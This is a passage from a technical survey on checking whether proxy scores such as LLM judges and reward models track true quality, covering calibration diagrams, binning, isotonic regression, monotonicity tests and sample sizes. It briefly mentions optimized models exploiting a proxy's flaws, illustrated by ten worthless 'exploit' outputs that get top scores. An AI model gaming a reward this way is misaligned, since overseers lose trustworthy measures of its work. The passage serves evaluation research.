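| 70–80% | 24 | 75.1% | 54.2% |
| 80–90% | 16 | 85.4% | 68.8% |
| 90–100% | 20 | 94.6% | 70.0% |

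The ECE is 0.120. The model was overconfident at the highest stated probabilities, where events with an average stated probability of 94.6% happened 70% of the time. The curve generally rises but has three drops. Two are tiny, and the third is from 72.4% (21 of 29 questions) to 54.2% (13 of 24). With so few questions, chance could have produced a drop this large, but a statistical test is needed to estimate how likely that is.

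The curves for the other four models are less trustworthy. GPT-5.2's turns down steeply, from 48.8% for stated probabilities in the 70s to 33.7% for those above 90%, and Nel calls the last figure worse than chance. But GPT-5.2 gave a probability below 50% on only one of the 300 questions, even though about 60% of them resolved "no" and its answers were right 65.3% of the time. It must often have answered "no" and then stated its confidence in that answer, not the probability of "yes". A separate table in the paper supports this reading. Answers with more than 90% confidence were wrong only 27.7% of the time.

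GPT-5.2's reversal is probably an artifact, because the horizontal axis shows the model's confidence in its own answer while the vertical axis shows how often the outcome was "yes". Some of Claude's numbers may have the same fault, because its answers were right 69.3% of the time but its stated probabilities were on the correct side of 50% only about 66% of the time. Before plotting, a tester should read a few dozen raw cases to check that the score and the gold measure refer to the same thing.

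### How bins hide and create reversals

Merging neighboring bins in Claude's table leaves five bins, with "yes" shares of 19.1, 34.2, 34.3, 64.2 and 69.4%, and removes all three drops. The ECE also falls from 0.120 to 0.103, although the forecasts are the same. Claude's stated probabilities were too low in the 60s and too high in the 70s, and these errors partly cancel when the two groups share a bin. Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues (2022) warn in *Calibrate* that in the worst case such errors cancel completely, so a bin can show no calibration error even when the forecasts in it are substantially miscalibrated.

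The diagram can't show whether merging bins removed noise or hid a real reversal. If the true curve never falls, no choice of bins can create a reversal given unlimited data, because the average over a higher range of scores can't be below the average over a lower one. False reversals therefore come from sampling noise, mostly in bins with few data points. But a wide bin can hide a real reversal no matter how much data there is.

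Bins usually have equal width, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, but this works badly when scores cluster. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found that nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stated confidences were either close to 25% or between 80 and 100%. With ten equal-width bins, most of the middle bins would be almost empty. Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023) point out in *TCE* that a crowded bin's average is close to the average of the whole data set, while sparse bins have too few cases to be reliable.

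Equal-count bins each hold the same number of cases, so they are wide where scores are rare and narrow where scores are common. In simulations, Roelofs and colleagues consistently found less bias in calibration error with equal-count bins. The choice of bins can also change whether a model looks well calibrated. Xenopoulos and colleagues show a model that looks well calibrated with equal-count bins but poorly calibrated between 0.5 and 0.9 with equal-width bins.

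Even so, equal-count bins can hide a proxy's most important failure, a small group of bad outputs with very high scores. In the earlier example of 300 outputs, the ten that scored 4 were all worthless exploits. With three bins of 100, the top bin contains those ten and 90 good outputs that scored 3. Average quality rises from 0.1 to 1.1 to 1.8, so the proxy passes. With ten bins of 30, the top bin contains the ten exploits and 20 good outputs, and average quality falls from 2 in the ninth bin to 1.33 in the tenth. Using one bin for each distinct score shows the full drop, from 2 to 0.

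Adding or removing a single bin can change the plot a great deal. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. The three diagrams look drastically different, and the ten-bin diagram has a sharp spike near 0.25 that Dimitriadis and colleagues attribute to a sparsely filled bin. There is no agreed rule for choosing the number of bins. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*, report that people usually use 10, 15 or 20.

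Kängsepp and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins by cross-validation. The tester computes the bin averages on one part of the data, checks how well they predict the gold labels in another part, and keeps the number of bins that predicts best. This is a sensible way to balance detail against noise over the whole curve. It is less suitable for finding a rare exploit, because ten bad cases in several thousand hardly affect the overall fit.

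A tester should draw the curve with several binnings, print the number of cases beside each point, and give the highest scores a bin of their own. If that bin has few cases, the tester can grade more outputs from it. This doesn't distort the curve as long as the extra outputs are picked at random from the bin, because each point depends only on the quality of the outputs in its own bin. Calculating the ECE, however, would require weighting each bin by its original share of the outputs. It also helps to draw a separate curve for each kind of task, since pooling can hide a reversal in one of them.

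Some papers plot quality for everything above each score threshold rather than within each bin. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* reports agreement rates this way, using the judge's confidence as the score. The resulting curve suits someone who will accept every verdict above a cutoff, but it can hide drops from one bin to the next. If we recompute Claude's figures this way, the three drops become one, from 66.3% for all stated probabilities of 60% or more to 63.3% for those of 70% or more.

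### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting curve among those that never fall. Given bin averages q_1, q_2 and so on, it chooses fitted values f_1 ≤ f_2 ≤ … that minimize

Σ n_b (q_b − f_b)².

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm solves this exactly. It moves from the lowest score to the highest, and whenever a value is below the one before it, it replaces both with their average, weighted by the number of cases. If the new average is below the value before it, the algorithm pools again.

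Suppose a tester has five bins of 100 outputs each, and the shares that human reviewers found acceptable are 0.40, 0.55, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.65. The algorithm accepts the rise from 0.40 to 0.55. The third value, 0.50, is below 0.55, so the algorithm pools the second and third bins, which have 105 acceptable outputs out of 200, and gives both the value 0.525. This is still above 0.40, so the first bin keeps its value. The fourth value, 0.70, is higher again, but the fifth, 0.65, is below it, so the algorithm pools the last two bins and gives both 0.675.

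| Bin | Raw share | Fitted share | Raw minus fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.525 | +0.025 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.525 | −0.025 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.675 | +0.025 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.675 | −0.025 |

The last column shows where the order fails and by how much. Here the failures are small and occur between neighboring bins, so the score separates three levels of quality but doesn't reliably separate bin 2 from bin 3, or bin 4 from bin 5. In Claude's forecasts, the fit gives 64.2% for both the 60s and the 70s. The raw value is 8.3 points above the fit in the 60s and 10 points below it in the 70s, while every other bin is within about 1 point of the fit.

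A worse failure affects more bins. If the third share were 0.20 instead of 0.50, pooling it with 0.55 would give 0.375, which is below the first bin's 0.40. The algorithm would then pool all three bins at 0.383. The fitted curve would be flat there, and a reader could not tell from it that a single bad bin was the cause, so the raw points belong on the same graph.

The method doesn't need predefined bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues run it on individual forecasts, so the data determine the number and position of the flat stretches, and each stretch serves as a bin. Anyone who repeats the analysis therefore gets the same diagram. In one set of 86 rain forecasts, each based on 52 weather simulations, the fitted chance of rain was 12.5% when 9 to 20 simulations predicted rain and 48.1% when 21 to 42 did.

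The drawback is that the diagram can never show a fall. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) notes that any violation of rising order shows up as a horizontal segment. But a horizontal segment can also mean that quality is truly constant over that range, or that a few unlucky cases broke the order. Dimitriadis and colleagues defend the constraint by arguing that falling curves are counterintuitive and that practitioners routinely dismiss them as artifacts. That is reasonable for professional rain forecasts but not for a reward model or a judge, because models under training may have learned to exploit its flaws, and a falling curve is what the tester is looking for.

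### The monotonic sweep

Roelofs and colleagues use the same constraint to choose the number of bins. Their monotonic sweep starts with one bin, then tries two equal-count bins, three, four and so on. It stops the first time a bin's average is lower than the previous bin's, and keeps the last binning whose averages were still in order. ECE computed with those bins was less biased than the usual version, especially in small samples.

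In a constructed example, twelve outputs sorted from lowest to highest score are labeled 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 1 1, where 1 means acceptable.

| Number of bins | Acceptable share in each bin | In order? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.33, 0.67 | Yes |
| 3 | 0, 0.50, 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 0, 0.67, 0.33, 1 | No |

The sweep stops at four bins, where the curve dips, and keeps the three-bin diagram, which rises from 0 to 1. It would have kept the same diagram whether the dip was noise or a real flaw in the score. A rising curve from the sweep is therefore no evidence that the true curve rises, because the procedure assumes that it does and discards any binning in which the curve dips.

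Roelofs and colleagues state this assumption openly and argue for it. Given unlimited data, a model trained by maximum likelihood (roughly, rewarded for assigning high probability to the correct answer) should have a curve that never falls, so they attribute observed dips to small samples or to differences between parts of the data. They add in a footnote that a model trained another way may have a falling curve, which may be a sign that it is a poor model for the task.

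This argument is fairly convincing for the image classifiers they studied. It is much weaker for a language model's 1-to-10 ratings, because training a model to predict text doesn't directly train those ratings to match quality. It is weaker still once optimization has produced outputs unlike anything in the proxy's training data. The sweep is a good way to estimate calibration error when there are independent reasons to believe the curve rises. It can also give an informal warning, since stopping at three bins with 10,000 graded cases suggests that the score is flat or out of order somewhere.

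### What recalibration can and cannot repair

A tester can use the fitted curve to correct the metric by replacing each score with the fitted quality at that score. This is called isotonic recalibration, and it works well for correcting scores that are too high or too low overall. A judge that consistently scores 23 points too high, as LLaMA-3-8B did in the earlier comparison with human raters, would match the raters on average after the correction.

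*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) corrected the scores of three language models that rated medical diagnoses more strictly than panels of experts did. It fitted a separate curve for each model and each aspect of quality, using 330 expert evaluations. The curves removed the average difference between the models' and experts' scores, but they also compressed the range, because low scores rose while the maximum stayed at 5. Differences between the systems under test therefore looked smaller after the correction, although their outputs had not changed.

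The corrected scores need checking on fresh data, because isotonic regression always has zero calibration error on the cases used to fit the curve, as *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that isotonic regression overfitted when the combined scores of several judges took only a few distinct values, and recommends a smoother curve with a few parameters instead.

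Recalibrating scores can't correct their order. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) proves that applying an always-increasing function to a set of scores leaves the highest score highest, so best-of-n selection chooses the same answer before and after. Isotonic regression has flat stretches, so it can turn a wrong order into a tie, but never into the right order.

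Isotonic regression can give misleading estimates, as the ten exploits show. Average quality at scores 1 to 4 is 0, 1, 2 and 0. Isotonic regression pools the 100 good outputs that scored 3 with the ten worthless ones that scored 4, and assigns both groups a quality of 200/110, or 1.82 out of 2. This is the correct average over the 110 outputs, but it is far too high for the ten worthless ones. Using the raw bin averages would correctly assign those ten a quality of 0, but a correction based on only ten outputs would usually be noisy.

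Fixing the order generally requires information beyond the score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) predicts quality from the judge's score and the response's length, then applies isotonic regression. Including length improved the ranking because judges often favor long answers regardless of quality. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) trains a new confidence estimate to rank reliable verdicts above unreliable ones, which reduced the number of reversals.

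Changing the judge's task can also help. *Localize-Then-Decide* attributes the disorder in its judges' confidence to the number of candidate answers, because a judge that must divide its probability among 20 answers gives little to any of them. It therefore has the judge pick a shortlist first and then choose from it. With 20 candidates, this cut Qwen2.5-72B's share of threshold pairs in the wrong order from the earlier 0.34 to 0.04 when the test was whether the shortlist included the human favorite, and to 0.02 for the final choice.

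## Telling a real reversal from sampling noise

The largest drop in Claude Opus 4.5's reliability diagram, from 72.4% to 54.2%, is about 1.4 times its standard error. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a drop at least that large about 8% of the time. The diagram has nine steps where such a drop could have appeared, so finding one is not surprising. The two bins contain only 53 questions in total, which is too few to tell whether the forecasts are in the right order.

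Statistical tests for reversals differ mainly in their null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the data contradict it. The null may be that the curve is flat, that it never falls, or that it fails to rise somewhere. When data are scarce, this choice determines which conclusion stands by default. The earlier example of five bins with 100 outputs each is useful for comparing these tests. In the comparison, z is the change divided by its standard error, and a single one-sided test at the 5% level has a cutoff of 1.645.

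| Step | Acceptable share | Change | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin 1 to 2 | 0.40 to 0.55 | +0.15 | 2.15 |
| Bin 2 to 3 | 0.55 to 0.50 | −0.05 | −0.71 |
| Bin 3 to 4 | 0.50 to 0.70 | +0.20 | 2.95 |
| Bin 4 to 5 | 0.70 to 0.65 | −0.05 | −0.76 |

### A flat curve as the null hypothesis

Trend tests start from a flat curve, on which quality has nothing to do with the score. The Cochran-Armitage test is for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether reviewers found an output acceptable. Its statistic is

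z = Σ d_b x_b / √(p(1 − p) Σ n_b d_b²),

where x_b is the number of acceptable outputs in bin b, n_b is the number of outputs there, p is the acceptable share overall, and d_b is the bin's number minus the average bin number. In the example, d runs from −2 to 2. The numerator is −80 − 55 + 0 + 70 + 130 = 65 and the denominator is √246.4, or 15.7, so z is about 4.1. A flat curve would give a value that high less than once in 50,000 tries.

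The observed curve falls at two of its four steps. The trend test doesn't check for these drops because its statistic is Pearson's correlation between bin number and outcome (0.185 here) multiplied by the square root of the number of cases. A significant result rejects a correlation of zero but gives no more information about the curve's shape than the correlation itself.

The Jonckheere-Terpstra test checks whether graded outcomes improve from lower bins to higher ones. It compares every output with every output in a higher bin, counts how often the one in the higher bin is better, and checks whether that count exceeds half the comparisons by more than would be expected by chance. If each original appears at every level of damage, Page's test is more suitable because it ranks the versions of each original separately.

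These tests are good for early screening, because a proxy that shows no trend in several hundred cases probably isn't worth more work. But a flawed proxy can easily pass. The scorer that gave its top score to ten worthless outputs still had a correlation of 0.80 over 300 outputs, or a z of about 14.

### A rising curve as the null hypothesis

An auditor who suspects a reversal can assume that the curve never falls and look for evidence against this. *Testing Monotonicity of Regression* (Bowman, Jones and Gijbels, 1996) measures how much smoothing it takes to remove every fall. Smoothing replaces the quality at each score with an average over nearby scores, and the bandwidth sets how far "nearby" extends. The tester widens the bandwidth until the curve no longer falls, then checks whether that bandwidth is suspiciously large by comparing it with the bandwidths that many simulated data sets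 need. Each simulated data set is the smoothed curve plus resampled noise.

This test can report a false reversal when a proxy levels off. A plateau doesn't violate the null hypothesis, but noise makes the estimated curve wobble along it, and removing the wobbles takes a lot of smoothing. Kostyshak (2025), in *Flatness-Robust Critical Bandwidth*, simulated a curve with a flat stretch and no falls. At a nominal 5% level, the test wrongly reported a reversal in half of the samples of 100 and in all of the samples of 10,000. Kostyshak's remedy is to exclude the parts of the curve whose slope might be zero and test the rest, which kept false alarms at or below 6%. The drawback for oversight is that the procedure can exclude the highest scores if data there are sparse, because the slope is then too uncertain to rule out zero. Hall and Heckman, in *Testing for monotonicity of a regression mean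 by calibrating for linear functions*, avoid the original flaw by measuring slopes over short intervals and setting the cutoff so that the test works well on flat curves.

The most flexible test of this kind comes from Chetverikov (2012), in *Testing Regression Monotonicity in Econometric Models*. It examines windows of many widths along the score axis. Within each window, it adds up

(Y_i − Y_j) × sign(X_j − X_i)

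over pairs of outputs, weighted by how close they are to the window's center. Y is quality and X is the score, so a pair counts as positive when the lower-scoring output is better. Dividing each window's total by its standard error gives a measure of the local reversal, and the test statistic is the largest of these. The tester finds the cutoff by simulating noise around a flat curve, the hardest case for avoiding false alarms.

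A test can use narrow windows to find a short dip and wide windows to find a gentle decline. Adding windows raises the cutoff, but only slowly. If a tester already suspects a reversal among the highest scores, restricting the windows to that range lowers the cutoff and makes a reversal there easier to detect. The tester must choose the range before seeing the results.

All these tests favor the proxy when data are scarce. A developer who has only 50 outputs graded will rarely find a statistically significant reversal, so finding none may just mean that the sample was too small to detect one.

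### Requiring evidence at every step

The burden of proof can instead fall on the person claiming that the curve rises. Finance researchers faced this problem when they sorted stocks into portfolios by some characteristic and compared only the returns of the top and bottom groups. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Monotonicity in asset returns*, proposed using the smallest step between adjacent groups as the test statistic. If that step is large enough, the curve rises throughout.

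The test's null hypothesis is a curve that is flat or falling everywhere, which leaves out curves that rise at some steps and fall at others. The cutoff comes from resampling the data as if the curve were flat. With five equal bins and a flat curve, all four observed steps are positive only about once in 120 samples. The 5% cutoff is therefore below zero, so a curve can pass the test as rising even if it falls at some step in the sample.

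Romano and Wolf (2013), in *Testing for monotonicity in expected asset returns*, show that the test can wrongly declare a strict rise when one of a curve's N steps is flat and the rest rise steeply. If the estimates of the steps are independent, this happens with probability up to α^(1/N), where α is the nominal error rate. For ten steps and α = 0.05, that is 74%. In their simulations, the false-positive rate reached about 70%. They conclude that the test can establish a curve's direction only if the curve is already known to be monotone, which is what someone testing a proxy is trying to find out.

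They recommend computing z for every step and declaring the curve rising only if the smallest z exceeds about 1.645. This needs no correction for the number of steps, because any step that doesn't truly rise has at most about a 5% chance of passing. The five-bin example fails, since its smallest z is −0.76.

The rule is strict, and it gets harder to pass with more bins. In one of Romano and Wolf's simulations, a truly rising curve with ten steps passed less than 5% of the time. With the same total rise in five steps, it almost always passed. They add that the number of bins must not be chosen using the data used for the test. That rules out taking bins from the monotonic sweep, which keeps only binnings whose averages rise.

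A single verdict also doesn't show where the evidence is good. *Multiple Testing of a Function's Monotonicity* (Zhao and Kaplan, 2025) therefore tests each step separately, in both directions. On a flat curve with ten bins, nine separate tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm more than a third of the time. Zhao and Kaplan use a higher cutoff that keeps the chance of any false finding in a given direction at about 5%. They report an "inner" set of steps where the data show a rise and an "outer" set where the data don't show a fall.

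One example is average log weekly income by years of education, for 29,501 people. The average fell between 10 and 11 years of education, with a z of 1.66. That just exceeds the cutoff for a single test, but it is below the 2.40 cutoff for testing all six steps together. No step showed a significant fall by that stricter cutoff, so the outer set contained all six steps, while the inner set contained only three.

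In the five-bin example, the cutoff for four steps is about 2.24, and only the rise from bin 3 to bin 4 exceeds it. A stepdown procedure lowers the cutoff once one step has passed. With three steps left, the cutoff is about 2.13, and the rise from bin 1 to bin 2 barely exceeds it. The steps from bin 2 to bin 3 and from bin 4 to bin 5 remain undecided. An overseer could therefore defend preferring bin 2 to bin 1 and bin 4 to bin 3, but not a preference between bins 4 and 5.

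This approach is the most useful for someone who must justify trusting a score, but Chetverikov's test is better for someone trying to prove the score is flawed.

### How many cases a reversal needs

With 100 cases per bin, a test would detect a true fall from 70% to 65% only about 19% of the time. The number of cases per bin needed to detect a fall from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power, at a one-sided 5% level, is roughly

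n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For a fall from 70% to 65%, this gives about 1,080 cases per bin. A fall to 60% needs about 280, and a fall to 50% needs about 70. Testing several steps at once raises these numbers because the cutoff is higher. Ordinary evaluations are therefore large enough to detect a severe exploit but not a mild one. The same arithmetic limits comparisons between near-equal systems. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimates that separating the third- and fourth-ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions, would take about 40,660 questions.

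Showing that every step rises takes even more data. Suppose the true shares in five bins are 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70%. A trend test needs only about 60 cases per bin for 80% power. Romano and Wolf's rule might need as many as 2,150 per bin, because all four steps have to pass.

Counting every observed fall as a flaw in the proxy is a mistake, because sampling noise can also cause falls. For example, ten bins of 100 cases each might have true rates that rise from 50% to 68% in steps of 2 points. The difference between adjacent bins has a standard error of about 7 points, so each step has nearly a 40% chance of appearing to fall. On average, about 3.5 of the nine steps will appear to fall, counting a tie as half, even though the true rate rises at every step. A trend test would typically give a z of about 3.7, which is strong evidence of a rising trend. A reader who rejects any proxy whose observed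 curve falls at some step would reject this one almost every time.

### Setting the smallest drop that matters

A non-significant reversal doesn't mean the metric has passed, because the data may also be compatible with a large fall. In the five-bin example, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the fall from bin 4 to bin 5 is 0.05 + 1.645 × 0.066, or about 16 points. The true curve might also rise there by a few points. Zhao and Kaplan criticize an earlier argument for rising incomes on similar grounds. That argument relied on a confidence band wide enough to contain a rising curve, but a band can contain one even when every estimated step falls.

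Requiring a strict rise everywhere can be too demanding, since many useful scores have plateaus. Romano and Wolf say it isn't clear how to design a test that establishes the weaker claim that a curve never falls. A practical alternative is to choose a margin, the smallest fall that would matter, and pass a step if the upper confidence limit on its fall is below that margin.

The margin should depend on the consequences of a fall in quality. Suppose a team publishes the outputs in its top bin without review, about 1,000 a month. If the acceptable share there is 5 points lower than in the bin below, the team publishes 50 more bad outputs a month than if the two bins were equally good. If it could tolerate 50 but not 100, a margin of 5 points is reasonable. The team has to write the margin down before seeing the curve. Otherwise, if the upper limit on the fall turns out to be 16 points, it may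 be tempted to set the margin at 17.

If neighboring bins are truly equal at 67.5%, ruling out a 5-point fall with 80% power takes about 1,085 cases per bin. If quality rises from 65% to 70%, 270 are enough. Small falls can also add up. Four successive 4-point falls would each be within the 5-point margin but would leave the last bin 16 points below the first. Applying the margin to every pair of bins is therefore safer, and takes ten comparisons for five bins. If all ten must pass, no correction for multiple tests is necessary, though the chance of passing them all is lower.

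### Repeated prompts and models

The calculations so far assume independent cases, but evaluators often collect several answers to the same prompt. The usual adjustment is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as

1 + ρ(n̄ − 1),

where n̄ is the average number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. Suppose each bin of 100 contains five answers to each of 20 prompts, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the 100 answers are worth about 33 independent ones. The trend test's z shrinks from 4.1 to 2.4, and detecting the 5-point drop takes about 3,240 answers per bin.

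The effect of clustering on error bars varies a lot. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared research proposals in 1,200 pairs drawn from 200 shared contexts, and resampling whole contexts widened the confidence intervals by 11 to 27%. According to *evalci* (2026), clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as naive ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the standard error of an average score that adds the products of deviations from the mean for each pair of answers in the same cluster. These products are mostly positive when answers in a cluster tend to be good or bad together.

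For a whole curve, clustered resampling is easier. The tester draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each prompt together, recalculates every step, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval for each step. This also works when answers to one prompt fall into different bins, and clustering can then make the estimated difference between bins more precise. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found a similar effect when ranking models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks from several code repositories. Resampling individual tasks left 13 models in the leading tier, but the clustered method left four, probably because a hard repository lowers every model's score, so much of the variation cancels out when models are compared.

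The clusters to resample are prompts if the claim is about scoring new prompts, and models if it is about scoring new models. In the second case, grading more answers from the same dozen models adds little information. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters and warns that with 11 to 20 models, tests at a nominal 5% level give false positives 8 to 12% of the time.

Some analysts leave out comparisons with too little data. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) did this for 828 of its 1,758 main comparisons, so that tests with little chance of detecting a difference wouldn't make the significance threshold stricter for the others. This is sensible when looking for differences, but in a test of a proxy, the smallest bin often has the highest scores, so a report has to list any omitted step as untested.

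### U-shapes and the two-lines test

Quality may rise with the proxy score up to a point and then decline. Researchers usually test for this by fitting a quadratic, y = ax + bx² + c, and checking whether b is significant. But a quadratic curve must change direction at some point, so the fit can show a decline even when the true curve only levels off.

For example, suppose quality equals the score for scores of 1 to 5 and stays at 5 for scores of 6 to 10, with equally many outputs at each score. The best-fitting quadratic peaks at a score of about 7.7 and then falls by about half a point, although quality never falls. An overseer relying on this fit would cap the score for no reason.

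*Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) proposes fitting one straight line to the low scores and another to the high scores. The data support a U-shape, upright or inverted, only if the slopes have opposite signs and are both significant. The lines need not meet at the breakpoint, because each should estimate the average slope in its own range. An algorithm Simonsohn calls "Robin Hood" chooses the breakpoint to give more data to the line with weaker evidence. The journal version, *Two Lines*, reports that quadratic regression can wrongly find a U-shape up to 100% of the time, for instance when the true curve is a logarithm, which always rises. *With or Without U?*, by Lind and Mehlum, offers a stricter test based on a quadratic, but Simonsohn argues that it is valid only if the true curve is itself quadratic.

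In *Bending Over Backwards* (2025), Simonsohn applied the two-lines test to a published claim that moderate use of AI makes workers most creative. The study had 188 pairs of workers and supervisors, and its quadratic peaked at 4.5 on a 7-point scale of AI use. The test showed no significant U-shape (p = 0.81). About 38% of the workers had values between 1 and 2, where creativity rose steeply, and fewer than 10% had values of 6 or more. The quadratic bent downward at high AI use mainly because it was fitted to the steep rise at low use. When Simonsohn removed the workers with the lowest values, the decline at high use disappeared.

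The two-lines test needs standard errors that allow for different amounts of noise in different ranges. Without them, the test gave false positives about 20% of the time on a counterexample from Yair Heller. The test also checks only for a decline across the whole upper range, so it can miss a dip in the middle of the curve, or a small group of exploits at the very top that doesn't turn the second slope negative. The individual steps therefore still need to be checked.

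## Checking the range in which decisions are made

The tests in the previous section treat every step of a curve alike, but most decisions fall in a small part of it. A team choosing a new customer-service agent usually compares a few strong candidates, so it gains little from using a score to distinguish them from a broken one. The decision range is the part of the score range in which people make choices. A proxy can rank candidates of widely varying quality almost perfectly and still perform close to chance when ranking those within the decision range.

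This doesn't require any special flaw in the proxy. Suppose a score equals quality plus random error of constant size. If s is the standard deviation of quality and e that of the error, the correlation is

r = s / √(s² + e²).

If a score has a correlation of 0.94 with quality across the whole field, the standard deviation of its error (e) is about 0.36 times the standard deviation of quality (s). Among candidates whose quality varies only a quarter as much, the same score has a correlation of 0.57, assuming its error stays the same size.

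### Outliers in machine translation

The standard metric in machine translation was BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) judged such metrics by the Pearson correlation between systems' average scores and their human ratings. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found that a few unusually bad systems produced much of this correlation. Removing two outliers from the 22 English-to-German systems lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.97 to 0.81, and that of YiSi-2, a metric that uses no reference translation, from 0.92 to −0.01. For English to Kazakh, removing outliers lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.85 to 0.58.

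A system counted as an outlier if its human rating was more than 2.5 robust standard deviations from the median. This rule left out the metric's score because an odd combination of rating and score may be the metric's error, and the test should keep such errors. Removing outliers can also raise a metric's correlation with human ratings. BLEU's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97 for Gujarati to English, where most metrics had scored a bad system too highly.

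Recomputing the correlation for only the best systems works poorly because correlations are very unstable in small groups. For German to English, BLEU agreed perfectly with the human ratings for the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation for the top four was −1. Mathur and colleagues therefore also compared systems in pairs. Most papers reported BLEU gains of 1 to 2 points, and gains of that size matched a real improvement in human judgment only about half the time. Raters could not separate the two systems in more than half the pairs with a statistically significant BLEU difference of up to 3 points, and in about a quarter of those with a difference of 3 to 5.

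The field has since moved to pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a metric ranks in the same order as human raters do. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) applied it to a very large collection of human judgments and concluded that relying on BLEU alone had led to bad deployment decisions. WMT used pairwise accuracy from 2021 to 2023, then switched to a "soft" version that also compares how certain each pair's ranking is under the metric and under the human ratings. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 as a judge scored 0.849 on the soft version and BLEU 0.770.

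A single accuracy figure still mixes easy pairs with hard ones. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) therefore sorts 6,530 system pairs by the gap in their scores and measures accuracy at each gap. On the fitted curve, a BLEU gap of 1.39 points gives 70% accuracy and a gap of 2.34 gives 80%. The curve levels off at about 88%, so no BLEU gap gives 90%. CometKiwi, a metric trained on human ratings, reaches 90% at a gap of 0.85 on its own scale.

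How often BLEU agrees with human raters also depends on how the two systems are related. A gain of 2 BLEU points matched the raters' judgments about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but about 55% of the time when different teams had built them.

Summarization has the same problem. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) found that papers typically reported gains of 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a reference summary. On two data sets, the metric's rank correlation (Kendall's τ) with human ratings was 0.45 and 0.73 over all pairs of systems, but 0.08 and 0 over pairs within 0.5 points of each other. Without ties, a τ of 0.08 means that the metric and the human ratings order 54% of pairs the same way. The first data set has only about 24 of these close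 pairs, and Deutsch and colleagues warn that there may be too few human ratings to separate similar systems reliably.

A metric can also be least accurate at the low end of the quality range. Deviyani and Diaz (2025), in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, damaged translations slightly and checked whether metrics scored the originals higher. Accuracy was lowest for poor translations and rose almost linearly with quality. That would matter to a team improving a small, weak model. But dropping a word from a bad translation may hardly make it worse, so the low accuracy may be partly due to the test rather than the metrics.

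### A judge tested on 25 agents

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested a procedure that companies use to choose between versions of a customer-service agent. One language model plays the customer, another rates the conversation from 1 to 7, and the company releases the version with the higher average. The gold measure is a verifiable reward, based mainly on whether the agent left the shop's or airline's database in the correct state. Code alone checks the airline tasks. For the retail tasks, a language model also checks the outcome, which changed the result in 4.5% of cases. The test covered 25 agents (13 models from six providers, nearly all at two temperature settings) in about 3,700 conversations.

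The main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, ranked the agents almost as the reward did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. But it preferred the worse agent in 27 of the 87 near-equal pairs (31%), where success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, compared with 0.9% of the 211 other pairs. The 95% interval for the 31% error rate, based on resampling whole models, is 11.6 to 50.0%, so the judge might be fairly good at close comparisons or no better than chance. The error rate was 45% for differences below 5 points and 26% for those below 15. Close comparisons are common in practice, since 55% of the pairs among the better half of the agents were near-equal.

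A gap between two groups of agents helps explain the high overall correlation. Fifteen agents have average judge scores of at least 4.16, and the other ten have at most 2.69. Every agent in the higher group also has a better reward than every agent in the lower one, so judge score and reward give the same order for at least 150 of the 300 possible pairs. Among the top 11 agents, none of the four judges tested had scores that correlated significantly with the reward.

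Some of the 31% probably comes from error in the gold measure. The standard errors of the success rates are mostly 3 to 4 points. If two agents truly differed by 3 points, and each rate had an independent standard error of 3 points, the measured rates would be in the wrong order about 24% of the time, and even a perfect judge would seem to make mistakes.

Bodhwani and colleagues argue against this explanation because different scorers made different errors. At least one of five scoring methods was wrong on 60 of the near-equal pairs, but all five were wrong on only four. Yet they also found that averaging the four judges left 27 errors, and attribute this limit to the resolution of the reward. The test shows that a team can't rely on this judge for close comparisons, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from the judge's errors. Running each agent on more tasks would help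 separate those errors from the effect of the reward's limited resolution.

### Reporting error by the size of the gap

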